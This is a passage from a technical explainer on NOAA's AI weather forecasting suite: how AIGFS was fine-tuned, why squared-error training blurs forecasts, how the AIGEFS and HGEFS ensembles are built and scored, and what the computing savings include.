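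The retrained version was more accurate at short range, and the fine-tuned one improved more on GFS overall. The two versions differed in both their targets and their training forecasts, so comparing them does not show which difference mattered more. Tabas and colleagues plausibly attribute the short-range advantage to training on short forecasts, but GDAS targets could also have contributed.

AIGFS version 1.0 probably comes from the fine-tuned version, because Wang and colleagues describe its training data as a combination of NOAA's analyses, ERA5 and HRES. The retrained version used only GDAS as its target.

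### What the training rewards

Both versions used GraphCast's original loss, a weighted mean squared error. For one practice forecast it is

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{83} a_i\,w_j\left(\frac{\hat{x}_{t,i,j}-x_{t,i,j}}{s_j}\right)^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{t,i,j}$ is the forecast of quantity $j$ at grid point $i$ after $t$ steps, and $x_{t,i,j}$ is the value in the target analysis. $T$ is the number of steps and $N$ is the number of grid points.

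Dividing by $s_j$, the typical six-hour change in each quantity, makes errors in different units comparable. If the typical changes are 3 °C for temperature and 4 metres per second for wind, a temperature error of 1.5 °C counts the same as a wind error of 2 metres per second. The area weight $a_i$ makes points near the poles count for less, as in RMSE.

The weight $w_j$ sets the importance of each quantity. For the pressure levels, it is proportional to pressure. The 13 pressures add up to 6,025 hPa, so the 1000 hPa level gets 16.6% of the total and the 50 hPa level gets 0.8%. This makes some physical sense, since most of the air is low down, but it probably contributes to the large errors near the top.

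### Why squared error produces blurring

The square in the formula causes blurring. Suppose a storm will produce a peak of 10 units in one of two neighbouring grid cells and 0 in the other, but the starting data don't show which cell will get the peak.

A forecast that puts the storm in one cell is right half the time, with no error. The other half of the time, it misses the real peak and also predicts one where nothing happens, which meteorologists call the double penalty. Its squared error is then 10² + 10² = 200, so its expected squared error is 100. A forecast of 5 in both cells is off by 5 in each wherever the storm goes, so its squared error is always 25 + 25 = 50.

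Training that minimises squared error will therefore choose 5 and 5, a forecast that can't come true. More generally, the value that minimises the expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. As the lead time grows, the storm could be in more places, and the average gets flatter:

| Cells where the peak could be | Commit to one cell | Spread the peak evenly | Forecast no peak |
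|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 150 | 75 | 100 |
| 10 | 180 | 90 | 100 |

If a storm could be in any of ten cells, the best forecast has a value of 1 in each. By this measure, forecasting a storm of the right strength in the wrong cell is much worse than forecasting no storm at all.

Subich and colleagues derive the same result for any partly predictable quantity. Let the real values vary with a standard deviation of 1, the forecasts vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the correlation between them be $\rho$. The expected squared error is then

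$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho$$

which is smallest when $\sigma = \rho$. If the correlation is 0.6, the best forecast under squared error has only 60% of the real variation. A full-strength forecast, with $\sigma = 1$, has an error of 0.8, and the weakened one has an error of 0.64. Small features are harder to predict than large ones, so they fade first.

Researchers tracked temperature waves about 400 km long, roughly 1.5 km above the ground, while training a coarser version of GraphCast. The waves in the forecasts quickly weakened to match how well the network could predict them, then partly recovered as its predictions improved. When the researchers extended the training forecasts from six hours to 72, the longer forecasts became smoother.

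GFS doesn't blur in this way because it isn't trained to minimize squared error. Its equations produce a storm in a definite place, so it incurs the double penalty when that place is wrong. Some of GraphCast's advantage over physics-based models in squared-error scores could therefore come from blurring. Lam and colleagues also compared the models after allowing for this.

Physics-based models make realistic single forecasts without an ensemble, and Subich and colleagues see no reason why a neural network should not do the same. They disagree with researchers who accept blurring in a single forecast and rely on an ensemble to show the range of sharp possibilities.

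### A loss that keeps storms at full strength

Version 1.1 of AIGFS, which NOAA introduced on 27 July 2026, replaces squared error at grid points with what the National Weather Service calls a spherical harmonic loss. Spherical harmonics are wave patterns on a globe, and any weather map is a sum of them, from waves that span the planet to short ripples. The wavenumber $k$ labels their size, and waves at $k = 100$ are about 400 km long.

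The notice does not give the formula, but version 1.1 very probably uses Subich and colleagues' spherical harmonic loss or a close variant. NOAA's *Participant Welcome Packet* (2026), for a workshop held the week before the upgrade, contains an abstract by Cui, Wang and colleagues on improving AIGFS's forecasts of hurricane intensity. They used an "adjusted mean squared error", which is the name Subich and colleagues gave their loss.

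The adjustment starts from ordinary squared error, rewritten wave by wave:

$$\text{MSE} = \sum_k \left(\sqrt{P_k}-\sqrt{Q_k}\right)^2 + 2\sqrt{P_k Q_k}\,(1-C_k)$$

$P_k$ is the power, or strength, of the forecast's waves of size $k$, and $Q_k$ is the power of the real waves of that size. $C_k$ measures how well the forecast and real waves line up. It is 1 when they are perfectly aligned, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when every crest meets a trough. The first part of the sum penalises errors in the waves' strength, and the second penalises errors in their position.

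The trouble is that $P_k$ also appears in the penalty for position. A network that can't place small waves correctly can reduce that penalty by making them weaker. Subich and colleagues closed this loophole by changing one factor:

$$\text{AMSE} = \sum_k \left(\sqrt{P_k}-\sqrt{Q_k}\right)^2 + 2\max(P_k, Q_k)\,(1-C_k)$$

Weakening the waves below their real strength no longer reduces the penalty for position, and it increases the penalty for strength.

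In the two-cell storm, the real pattern, 10 and 0, is the sum of an even part, 5 and 5, and a contrast, 5 and −5. Both forecasts get the even part right, so only the contrast contributes to the loss, and its power is 25 + 25 = 50. A forecast that commits to one cell gives the contrast its full strength. Its loss is zero if it picks the right cell, but if it picks the wrong one, $C = -1$ and the loss is 2 × 50 × 2 = 200. The expected loss is 100, as before.

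The flat forecast has no contrast, so its loss now includes 50 for the missing strength and, taking $C$ as 0, another 2 × 50 × 1 = 100 for position. This raises its loss from 50 to 150, which is higher than the sharp forecast's loss.

Subich and colleagues tested the new loss by fine-tuning the 13-level GraphCast on the HRES data that Google DeepMind had already used. The effective resolution, roughly the size of the smallest features that the model forecasts at a realistic strength, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, and forecasts of strong surface winds and tropical cyclones also improved. This test is better evidence for the loss than any comparison of AIGFS versions, because the network and the data stayed the same.

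The new loss cannot add information that is missing from the starting data. When a storm's position is uncertain, a sharp forecast will often put a realistic storm in the wrong place. That forecast may have a larger squared error than a blurred one, so a user who looked only at RMSE could mistake an improvement for a setback.

NOAA's developers have also found limits to the standard adjusted loss. In the workshop packet, Luo and colleagues report fine-tuning GraphCast with several forms of the loss on less than two years of GDAS data. In early results from a single hurricane, Ian in 2022, the standard adjusted loss gave a more realistic storm than squared error did, but the storm was still too weak. A variant that separates strength from position more completely seemed to recover more of the storm's strength.

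Other centres have kept squared error. Version 1.1 of ECMWF's single-forecast model, released in August 2025, still used it, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025).

### Wind speed instead of wind components

In version 1.1, NOAA also began calculating the loss for wind from speed and direction, rather than from the eastward and northward components separately. NOAA doesn't explain the change in its notice, but the averaging problem may be the reason.

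Suppose the eye of a hurricane in the northern hemisphere is equally likely to pass just north or just south of a town, bringing a wind of 40 metres per second from the west or from the east. The eastward component of the wind is then either 40 or −40, with an average of zero. The best forecast under squared error is therefore calm air, even though the wind speed is 40 metres per second in both cases. A loss that scores speed penalises this forecast while leaving the direction uncertain.

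### More data from NOAA's own system

The second major change in version 1.1 is fine-tuning on four years of GDAS analyses, or about 5,800 at four a day. This addresses the initial shock of starting from unfamiliar analyses. Four years also include four hurricane seasons and four winters, which give the network more examples of rare weather. Cui and colleagues say the recent GDAS data help the network adapt to the behaviour of NOAA's system.

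The notice does not mention European targets for this round of training. If the developers used GDAS for both inputs and targets, the network no longer has to convert one centre's analysis into another's as it forecasts.

Version 16 of GFS began in March 2021, so any unbroken four years of training data from its analyses up to July 2026 must include all of 2023, the year Tabas and colleagues had kept for their test. A fair test of version 1.1 therefore needs more recent weather.

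The match with GDAS may also be temporary. According to the workshop packet, version 17 of GFS, which links its atmospheric model to models of the ocean and sea ice, was nearing operational use in July 2026. Its analyses will probably have different systematic errors from version 16's, so NOAA may have to fine-tune AIGFS again.

### Practice on successive steps

The third change is to the practice forecasts. In multi-step training, the network uses its own predictions as inputs, as it does in a real forecast. The program adds up the errors from all the steps and traces each one back through the earlier steps to adjust the weights. The network can then learn to avoid small early errors that would grow later, whereas single-step training doesn't account for that growth.

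For the fine-tuned version, Tabas and colleagues started training with 12-step forecasts, where Google DeepMind had stopped, and extended them to 14 steps. The network therefore got little training on short forecasts with GDAS data before it was trained on long ones. It uses the same weights at every step, so a change that improves the forecast for day three can worsen the forecast for the first six hours.

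NOAA instead trained version 1.1 through successive steps up to 72 hours. The notice doesn't list the stages, but Subich and colleagues describe a similar schedule, with 25,000 weight updates on single six-hour steps followed by 7,500 on progressively longer forecasts. Single steps take less computing and allow larger changes to the weights, so most of the adaptation can happen in that stage. The longer forecasts then train the network to handle its own errors.

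### What NOAA reports about version 1.1

The National Weather Service says the changes together improve forecasts of tropical cyclone intensity and precipitation and reduce blurring at longer lead times. It gives no numbers, does not separate the effects of the changes and makes no claim about the first two days, when the successive steps should help most. Cui and colleagues report a smaller bias in cyclone intensity than in version 1 and better headline scores for most variables. In the same packet, Shi and colleagues write that NOAA was still evaluating version 1.1, especially for cyclone intensity.

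NOAA has published conflicting accounts of which version introduced the new loss. According to the December 2025 entry in NOAA's *Change Log* for Project EAGLE, version 1.0 introduced a spherical harmonic loss and revised weights for the pressure levels, and the resulting hurricane intensity forecasts are comparable to those of GFS. According to the National Weather Service's notice, version 1.1 introduced the new loss.

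The notice is probably right. In October 2025, Wang and colleagues described version 1.0's intensity forecasts as "somewhat degraded" compared with GFS, and NOAA repeated the warning at launch in December. Cui and colleagues also treat version 1 as the older model that their new loss improves on. The log entry can't be a misdated description of the July upgrade, because NOAA had the same wording online by the end of May 2026. It may describe work that the developers had finished but did not include in the December launch.

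It is less clear which version of AIGFS uses the revised pressure-level weights, which Tabas and colleagues had planned to reduce the large errors near the top of the model. The log lists them under version 1.0, but the notice of version 1.1 does not mention them. Until NOAA publishes the weights it used, users have reason to be cautious with AIGFS forecasts above the 100 hPa level.

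## How the AI and hybrid ensembles work

GraphCast always computes the same forecast from the same two starting states and weights. AIGEFS therefore varies both the starting states and the weights to produce 31 different forecasts.

### Where the 31 forecasts come from

AIGEFS takes its starting states from GEFS, which gets them from an ensemble Kalman filter. This form of data assimilation runs many short forecasts and corrects each one towards the observations. The corrected states differ more where observations are sparse, so their differences represent uncertainty about the weather at the start.

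The different weights come from fine-tuning. NOAA saved copies of the weights at several points as training changed them, according to Frolov and colleagues. Two copies may fit past weather about equally well but predict different rates of deepening for a particular storm. These differences represent uncertainty about the model. GEFS represents that uncertainty by making random changes to its approximate formulas as it runs.

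*Development of a hybrid ML and physical model global ensemble system* (Wang, Tabas and colleagues, 2025) explores several ways of building the ensemble. *Understanding Similarities and Differences Between Data-Driven AI Model-Based and Physics Model-Based Ensemble* (Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the one that NOAA's modelling centre later tested. It pairs each of 30 saved sets of weights with a different one of GEFS's 30 altered starting states. A control forecast, which uses the standard weights and the unaltered starting state, brings the ensemble to 31 members.

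Earlier tests had shown that varying the starting states alone gave too little spread. If two sources of spread are independent, their variances add. For example, if varying the starting states alone would produce a spread of 0.8 °C and varying the weights alone would produce 0.6 °C, varying both gives $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.36} = 1.0$ °C.

Pairing each starting state with only one set of weights keeps the ensemble small, since running every combination would take 900 forecasts. But some sets of weights are probably better than others. When Du and colleagues checked which member came closest to the actual weather a week ahead, a few AI members were closest far more often than the rest, while the closest forecasts were spread more evenly among GEFS members. Turning a count of members into a probability assumes that all members are equally likely to be right, so AIGEFS may need more statistical correction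 than GEFS.

### Why the spread can be too small

In a reliable ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more member. If the members vary around their shared centre with standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical error of the average of $M$ members is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{M}}$$

With 31 members, the error should be only 1.6% larger than the spread. If it is much larger, the ensemble is overconfident.

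AIGEFS is prone to this because its sets of weights all come from the same Google DeepMind network and the same NOAA data, so they share errors that don't add to the spread. Suppose the spread of 1.0 °C correctly describes the unpredictable part of the weather, but all the networks also share an error of 0.75 °C. The typical error of their average is then about $\sqrt{1.0^2 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$ °C, a quarter more than the spread. AIGEFS needs only about 9% of GEFS's computing, which makes it easier to add members, but more members wouldn't remove the shared error.

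Blurring also narrows the ensemble's spread. In the earlier example of a storm that would hit one of two grid cells, training on squared error led the network to forecast 5 in both cells. If all 31 members do that, the spread in those cells is zero even though the storm's position is uncertain. In a useful ensemble, some members would put the storm in one cell and some in the other.

Small differences may also grow more slowly in a neural network. In a physics-based model, an error in one thunderstorm can spread to larger weather systems over many short time steps, but a network that advances six hours at a time may skip much of that process. Du and colleagues suggest this as one reason the ranking of the AI members changed less from place to place than the ranking of GEFS members at shorter lead times.

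The AI ensemble and GEFS were compared on two 16-day forecasts for the contiguous United States, starting on 27 February and 1 July 2024. In both ensembles, the error exceeded the spread until about day 10 and roughly matched it afterwards. The AI ensemble started with less spread than GEFS, caught up around day 10 and had more after two weeks. Two forecasts are too few to show how reliable an ensemble is, because the error of any one forecast depends partly on luck. But the AI ensemble's smaller early spread fits NOAA's statement at launch that it was still working on AIGEFS's range of outcomes.

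### Networks trained to produce random forecasts

Google DeepMind's GenCast is a diffusion model. It starts with random noise and refines it in stages into a plausible next state of the atmosphere, so different noise gives a different state. It is trained to produce possible outcomes rather than their average, so each forecast can keep sharp detail. Tabas and colleagues note that GenCast outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on several measures, and Du and colleagues planned to test a diffusion model at NOAA.

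AIFS ENS, ECMWF's AI ensemble, also has a random input. ECMWF trained the first version with a loss that scored several forecasts together, so the network scored best when they differed by the right amount. Version 2, introduced on 12 May 2026, replaced that loss with one that scores the forecasts at several spatial scales. ECMWF's documentation for version 2 lists only the unaltered starting state as the initial condition. If so, all the differences between the forecasts must come from the random input.

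NOAA's method has the advantage of simplicity because it uses a network designed for single forecasts and weights that fine-tuning already produces. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) explores the related idea of randomly changing the weights of a trained network.

Like AIGFS, an AI ensemble may need to be fine-tuned again when the analyses it starts from change. ECMWF found that AIFS ENS version 1 performed worse when started from analyses made by the centre's new physics-based system. ECMWF therefore fine-tuned version 2 on those analyses and upgraded both systems on the same day.

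### Scoring a range of forecasts

The RMSE of an ensemble's average says nothing about its spread. Forecasters therefore also use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole set of members with what happened. For members $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and an observed value $y$,

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}|x_m - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M}|x_m - x_n|$$

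The score is the ensemble members' average distance from the observation, minus a term that increases with their differences from one another. Lower scores are better, and for a single forecast the score is the absolute error.

If three ensemble members forecast 18, 20 and 22 °C and the observed temperature is 21 °C, their errors are 3, 1 and 1 °C, an average of 1.67 °C. The distances between pairs of members are 2, 2 and 4 °C. Each distance appears twice in the double sum, which therefore totals 16. Dividing by $2 \times 3^2 = 18$ gives 0.89, so the CRPS is $1.67 - 0.89 = 0.78$ °C.

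All three ensembles below have an average of 20 °C, so a score based only on the average couldn't separate them:

| Members (°C) | Average miss | Credit for differences | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 20, 22 | 1.67 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 20, 20, 20 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 7.00 | 4.44 | 2.56 |

The overconfident ensemble does worse than the one with a moderate spread, and the very wide one does worst of all.

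This version of the score favours larger ensembles. For reliable ensembles that differ only in size, going from 31 members to 62 multiplies the expected CRPS by 63/64, a reduction of about 1.6%. A "fair" version, which *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* uses, removes this advantage by dividing the double sum by $2M(M-1)$, and gives 0.33 in the first example above. Comparisons of HGEFS with its two halves therefore depend slightly on which version NOAA used.

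Developers often report a skill score, which is 1 minus the forecast's CRPS divided by the CRPS of a reference forecast, usually one made from past years' weather. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1. If the reference had a CRPS of 2.0 °C, the first ensemble would have a skill of $1 - 0.78/2.0 = 0.61$.

### Why pooling helps

HGEFS has no model of its own. It waits for GEFS and AIGEFS to finish and treats their 62 forecasts as one ensemble, so its average is the midpoint of the two ensembles' averages. The midpoint can be more accurate than either because some of their errors cancel. If the errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ have the same variance $s^2$ and a correlation of $r$,

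$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2}\right) = \frac{s^2 + s^2 + 2rs^2}{4} = \frac{s^2(1+r)}{2}$$

With $r = 0.8$, the variance falls to $0.9s^2$. The RMSE is its square root, $0.949s$, so pooling reduces the error by about 5%.

The gain disappears if one system is too much worse than the other. Let the weaker system's typical error be $k$ times the better one's. The average has a variance of $s^2(1 + k^2 + 2rk)/4$, which equals the better system's own $s^2$ when

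$$k^2 + 2rk - 3 = 0$$

For $r = 0.8$, the solution is $k = 1.108$. If the weaker system's error is more than about 11% larger, users would do better to ignore it than to give it equal weight. The margin depends heavily on the correlation:

| Error correlation | Gain from pooling equal systems | How much worse one can be before the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 30% |
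| 0.8 | 5% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 2.5% | 5% |

GEFS and AIGEFS start from the same states, so their errors are probably highly correlated early in the forecast. The correlation should also be high at very long range, because both ensemble averages drift towards normal weather for the season and miss the same departures from it. Combining the two therefore has the most room to improve the forecast at ranges in between, when the models handle the same weather differently.

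Unequal weights are another option. At the 11% break-even point, giving the better system three times the weight of the weaker one would still reduce the error by about 1.4%. HGEFS has 31 members from each system, so it weights the two equally everywhere and at every lead time.

Pooling also increases the spread. The variance of the pooled ensemble is the average variance within the two ensembles plus a quarter of the squared difference between their means. In the overconfident example above, the spread was 1.0 °C and the error 1.25 °C. Combining two such ensembles with $r = 0.8$ lowers the error to about 1.19 °C and raises the spread to about 1.08 °C. The error is then 10% larger than the spread, down from 25%.

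Other pooled forecasts show similar benefits. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) cites research in which a blend of five global ensembles beat the best of the five. It also cites a case in which ECMWF's single AI forecast improved a blend even where the AI forecast was less accurate than the centre's physics-based model. That can happen when the AI's errors differ enough from those of the other forecasts in the blend.

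HGEFS forecasts extend only 10 days, according to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*. The 16-day range that ForecastWatch gave for all three systems is therefore correct only for AIGFS and AIGEFS. The 10-day range includes most of the period in which Du and colleagues found too little spread in both ensembles.

Users who get only averages and standard deviations, as from LuckGrib's *Hybrid GFS Ensemble*, can miss a split between the GEFS and AIGEFS members. If the GEFS members cluster around 10 °C for a town and the AIGEFS members around 16 °C, the HGEFS average will be 13 °C, which hardly any member predicts. The large standard deviation would indicate disagreement, but users would have to look at the two ensembles separately to see that the members formed two clusters.

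### What NOAA's tests measured

Wang and colleagues reported in October 2025 that HGEFS consistently outperformed both GEFS and AIGEFS for all major atmospheric fields, including temperature at 2 metres and wind at 10 metres. The measures they named were CRPS skill, RMSE of the ensemble average, anomaly correlation and the ratio of spread to error. Their summary gives no scores or test period, so it doesn't show how large the improvement was.

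On RMSE and CRPS, an equal pool of two forecasts can never do worse than the average of their two scores. It beats the better forecast only if their errors differ enough, so NOAA's claim that the hybrid does this needs numerical evidence. Going from 31 members to 62 would lower the RMSE of a reliable ensemble's average by only about 0.8%, so a much larger gain would have to come from combining different models. A useful control would be an ensemble of 62 physics-based forecasts. Campos (2026), in NOAA slides on wave forecasting, describes how to get one with little extra computation by adding the GEFS run from 12 hours earlier to the latest one.

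NOAA's launch announcement in Ocean News rates AIGEFS both as comparable to GEFS and as 18 to 24 hours better. Neither the announcement nor NOAA's verification page, which now puts the gain at "an additional day", specifies a variable, score or threshold. The two ratings can hardly describe the same measurement, because a day is roughly how much global forecasts have improved per decade.

Both statements could be true in at least two ways. "Comparable" may summarise many variables, while the extra day may refer to a favourable one, such as the large-scale pressure pattern. Or the statements may refer to different weights. In *Using Ensemble AI Models to Better Predict Ramping Events*, Collier (2026) compares AIGEFS with an experimental NOAA ensemble that also uses GraphCast. Collier writes that developers trained the experimental weights on squared error at grid points and the AIGEFS weights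 on a spherical harmonic loss. The "comparable" rating could have come from the older weights and the extra day from the newer ones, but this is a guess.

If the ensemble used the new loss first, Collier's description might also explain why NOAA's change log and the National Weather Service's notice give conflicting dates for it. The July 2026 notice covers only AIGFS, so it is not evidence that AIGEFS changed that month.

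Du and colleagues' two forecasts don't show a one-day gain. The AI ensemble's average had a similar RMSE to the GEFS average for 2-metre temperature and the height of the 500 hPa level, and each had the lower error at times. After the first two or three days, the GEFS average reliably beat the GEFS control forecast. The AI average often didn't beat the AI control forecast, perhaps because the AI members were already so smooth that averaging them made little difference.

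The same study casts some doubt on how much AIGEFS can add to the pool. Du and colleagues compared the best and worst of each ensemble's 31 members at every grid point. The best AI member was usually no closer to the truth than the best GEFS member, and the worst was usually no further away. They concluded that GEFS already contained most of the information in the AI ensemble. That conclusion seems too strong, because an ensemble with more spread tends to have a more accurate best member and a less accurate worst one. The AI forecasts could still improve the pooled average. In the summer case, for example, the two ensembles sometimes had temperature biases of opposite sign, which would partly cancel.

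Better evidence should now be available on public websites with plots that compare the systems' forecasts with observations and analyses. The National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* announced these websites in June 2026.

### An outside test on wind power

Collier, a meteorologist at Energy Forecasting Solutions, tested the ensembles on 140 wind farms in Minnesota and Iowa with a combined capacity of about 17,000 megawatts. The test ran for 50 days, from 1 October to 19 November 2025, and focused on about 100 ramps, defined as changes in total output of at least 15% of capacity within six hours. An unexpected ramp can force grid operators to buy replacement power at short notice.

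GEFS forecast the ramps best, with an average error of about 15% at two days. HGEFS had the largest error, about 19%, which Collier attributes to the AIGEFS members diluting the forecast. But the average of two forecasts can't have a larger mean absolute error than both of them, so pooling alone can't explain why HGEFS did worse than GEFS and AIGEFS. Collier corrected each system's bias and spread separately before scoring it, which may be the reason.

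The slides are also inconsistent about CRPS. One ranks GEFS and HGEFS in the middle, with AIGEFS worst and the experimental AI ensemble best at most lead times. The summary ranks GEFS first and HGEFS last. The middle ranking for HGEFS is more plausible, because pooling GEFS and AIGEFS also can't, by itself, produce a worse CRPS than both of them.

This objection applies less to other results. Collier added each ensemble, at 30% weight, to a blend of 12 physics-based forecasts. On average, GEFS reduced the error by 3.3 percentage points and the experimental AI ensemble by 2.8, but AIGEFS increased it by 2.3. AIGEFS was evidently too inaccurate for ramps, or its errors too similar to those of the blend, to improve the blend at that weight.

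HGEFS was also worst at telling ramps from ordinary hours, one and two days ahead. The AI ensembles did best on increases in output at two days, and GEFS did best on decreases. Collier suggests varying the weights of the two halves with the weather situation instead of always weighting them equally.

Pooling improved the forecast range. Actual output fell between the lowest and highest members in 85–89% of ramps for GEFS and 92–97% for HGEFS. The expected shares for reliable ensembles of 31 and 62 members are 93.8% and 96.8%, so HGEFS came closer to its expected share. Selecting only hours with large changes makes any ensemble look somewhat too narrow. A grid operator deciding how much reserve power to hold might value the wider range more than a slightly better average.

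The test covers one region and one season, and Collier calls for longer tests. It also measures something much narrower than NOAA's scores for large-scale weather do. HGEFS could be the better ensemble for forecasting temperature across a continent and still forecast a sudden change in wind over Iowa poorly.

### Whether HGEFS was the first

Wang and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, NOAA was the first operational centre to pursue this kind of hybrid. At launch, NOAA claimed more broadly that, to its knowledge, it was the first organization in the world to implement one.

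Pooling ensembles is much older than AI forecasting. Campos describes a wave ensemble of 103 physics-based members, with 31 from NOAA, 21 from Canada's environment ministry and 51 from ECMWF. Researchers had also mixed AI and physics-based forecasts before HGEFS went live, as in the blend with ECMWF's AI forecast. ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, was operational by the summer of 2025, several months before NOAA's, but ECMWF runs it separately from its physics-based ensemble.

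NOAA may be the first to issue an official, regularly scheduled product that pools a full AI ensemble with a full physics-based one. That narrow claim is plausible, but NOAA has not backed it with a survey of what other weather services and private companies were running. A broader claim to be the first to pool the two at all is harder to support, because a company could have done so for its own customers without publishing anything about it.

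## What the computing savings include and leave out

A 16-day AIGFS forecast uses about 0.3% of the computing resources of a GFS forecast, and AIGEFS uses about 9% of what GEFS uses. NOAA could therefore run about 333 AIGFS forecasts with the resources needed for one GFS forecast, but only about 11 AIGEFS ensembles with those needed for one GEFS ensemble.

An AIGFS run takes about 40 minutes, according to NOAA's launch announcement in Ocean News. That averages 37.5 seconds for each of the 64 steps, including any time spent loading data and writing files. Wang and colleagues say AIGFS is four times faster than GFS, which implies that a GFS run takes about 160 minutes.

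### Why a trained network is cheap to run

With the two-minute steps of the earlier example, GFS needs 11,520 steps for 16 days, or one every 0.83 seconds to finish in 160 minutes. The network takes 45 times as long per step but needs only 1/180 as many steps, so it finishes four times as fast. GFS also needs many computers working together to solve its equations at 0.83 seconds a step.

The network replaces the equations with a fixed series of multiplications. To compute a message between two nodes of its mesh, it passes three lists of 512 numbers through two tables of weights, which takes about (1,536 × 512) + (512 × 512) = 1.05 million multiplications. With 327,660 edges and 16 rounds, the processor stage needs about 5.5 trillion multiplications for every six hours of forecast. A graphics processing unit (GPU) can do these quickly because it performs many at once. Tabas and colleagues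 ran the experimental predecessor of AIGFS out to 16 days in under four minutes on Nvidia A100 hardware, or less than 3.75 seconds per six-hour step.

### What NOAA probably counted

Neither the announcement nor Wang and colleagues' summary specifies the hardware or the unit used to calculate the percentages. Readers can check them against NOAA's job scripts, which set how much of the supercomputer each task can use. For the GFS forecast, NOAA reserves 112 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) for up to two and a half hours. Each 16-day GEFS member gets three nodes for up to four and a half hours. These times are limits, so the actual runs should be shorter.

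| Job | Nodes | Time limit | Maximum node-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFS forecast | 112 | 2.5 hours | 280 |
| One GEFS member | 3 | 4.5 hours | 13.5 |
| All 31 GEFS members | 93 | 4.5 hours | 418.5 |

Suppose AIGFS occupies one node for its 40 minutes, or 0.67 node-hours. If the GFS forecast finishes in two hours, it uses 224 node-hours, and AIGFS uses 0.3% of that. At the full time limit the share would be 0.24%. The same assumption works for the ensembles. Thirty-one AI forecasts would use 20.7 node-hours, which is 9% of GEFS if each GEFS member takes about two and a half hours. NOAA was therefore probably counting node-hours, with each AI forecast on a single node. (The 160 minutes implied for GFS is slightly over the script's limit, so "four times faster" is presumably rounded or includes some processing after the forecast.)

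The AI forecasts probably run on ordinary processors rather than GPUs. A forecast takes 40 minutes, ten times as long as the predecessor took on an A100 GPU, and the GFS and GEFS scripts request no GPUs. NCEP Central Operations' *NCEP WCOSS Implementation Standards* describes the operational hardware as Cray EX clusters in Manassas, Virginia, and Phoenix, Arizona.

The two percentages differ so much mainly because a GFS forecast takes far more computing than a GEFS member. GFS uses a finer grid, and halving the grid spacing of a physics-based model requires roughly eight times as much computing, because there are four times as many columns of air and the time steps are half as long. An AIGFS forecast, however, should take about as much computing as one AIGEFS member.

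Wang and colleagues describe the 9% as a comparison at the same resolution, so it is a better measure than the 333-fold figure of how much computing NOAA saves by replacing equations with a network. Much of the 333-fold saving comes from producing a coarser forecast, with 13 levels instead of 127 layers.

### HGEFS costs more than GEFS

HGEFS needs both GEFS and AIGEFS, so its forecasts take about 109% as much computing as GEFS alone, with AIGEFS adding the 9%. It saves no computing unless NOAA cuts GEFS. Dropping three of the 31 GEFS members would free about 9.7% of that ensemble's computing, just enough to run AIGEFS.

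NOAA has kept both GFS and GEFS running, so the new suite has so far added to its computing. In the launch announcement, NOAA Administrator Neil Jacobs spoke of delivering forecasts "at a lower cost". That describes the cost of an AI forecast, and NOAA has not yet shown that its total bill has fallen.

Still, adding 31 AI forecasts is worthwhile if they improve the ensemble, since together they use about as much computing as three GEFS members. *Development of a hybrid ML and physical model global ensemble system* presents the low computing requirements as an opportunity to run much larger ensembles. If 31 AI forecasts take 9% of the computing that GEFS uses, the full amount could run about 340.

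### The cost of training

Daryl Kleist of NOAA's Environmental Modeling Center told CBS News that the percentages ignore the cost of training. For the experimental version, Tabas and colleagues rented four cloud nodes with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each, and the fine-tuning and retraining together took about four weeks. If all 32 GPUs ran throughout, that comes to

$$32 \times 24 \times 28 = 21{,}504\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

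The total was probably lower, since the developers could sometimes get only one or two of the four nodes.

At four minutes a forecast, the same number of GPU-hours would produce about 320,000 forecasts. AIGFS and AIGEFS together need 128 a day, so that would be enough to run both for nearly seven years. The comparison is rough because the H100 is faster than the A100 that NOAA used to time the forecasts.

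Comparing training with GFS is harder still, because GFS runs on different hardware. If each of those 320,000 forecasts used 0.3% as much computing as a GFS run, training would equal about 970 GFS runs, or eight months of runs at four a day. This estimate is probably too high, because it converts GPU time into the longer time ordinary processors would need to run a neural network. A comparison by price or electricity could give a much smaller figure. Even by this estimate, replacing GFS with AIGFS would save as much computing within a year as training used.

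The estimate leaves out the computing used for Google DeepMind's original training and for producing the decades of analyses used as training data. AIGEFS should have added relatively little training computation, since its different sets of weights are copies that NOAA saved during fine-tuning.

The models also need computing for repeated training. The National Weather Service did not report how much computing was used to fine-tune version 1.1, and a new version of GFS could require another round of fine-tuning.

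### The cost of the starting data

NOAA's percentages almost certainly exclude data assimilation as well. NOAA's workflow guide, *Global Forecast System (GFS) Configuration*, lists making the analysis and running the forecast as separate jobs. NOAA reserves 27 nodes for up to an hour to run just the short GDAS forecast that each analysis starts from.

Even if the GFS forecast used its full limit of 280 node-hours, 0.3% of that would be less than one node-hour. The short GDAS forecast would use more than that even if it finished in a tenth of its allotted time, so NOAA's 0.3% figure for AIGFS can't include the GDAS forecast.

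Now add the short forecast to both sides, using the time limits:

$$\frac{0.84 + 27}{280 + 27} \approx 9\%$$

By this count, AIGFS uses about an eleventh as much computing as GFS, instead of a 333rd. Full assimilation takes more computing than this count includes, because the system also has to run an ensemble of short forecasts and combine the forecasts with the observations. NOAA reserves four nodes for up to 40 minutes for each group of forecasts in the ensemble.

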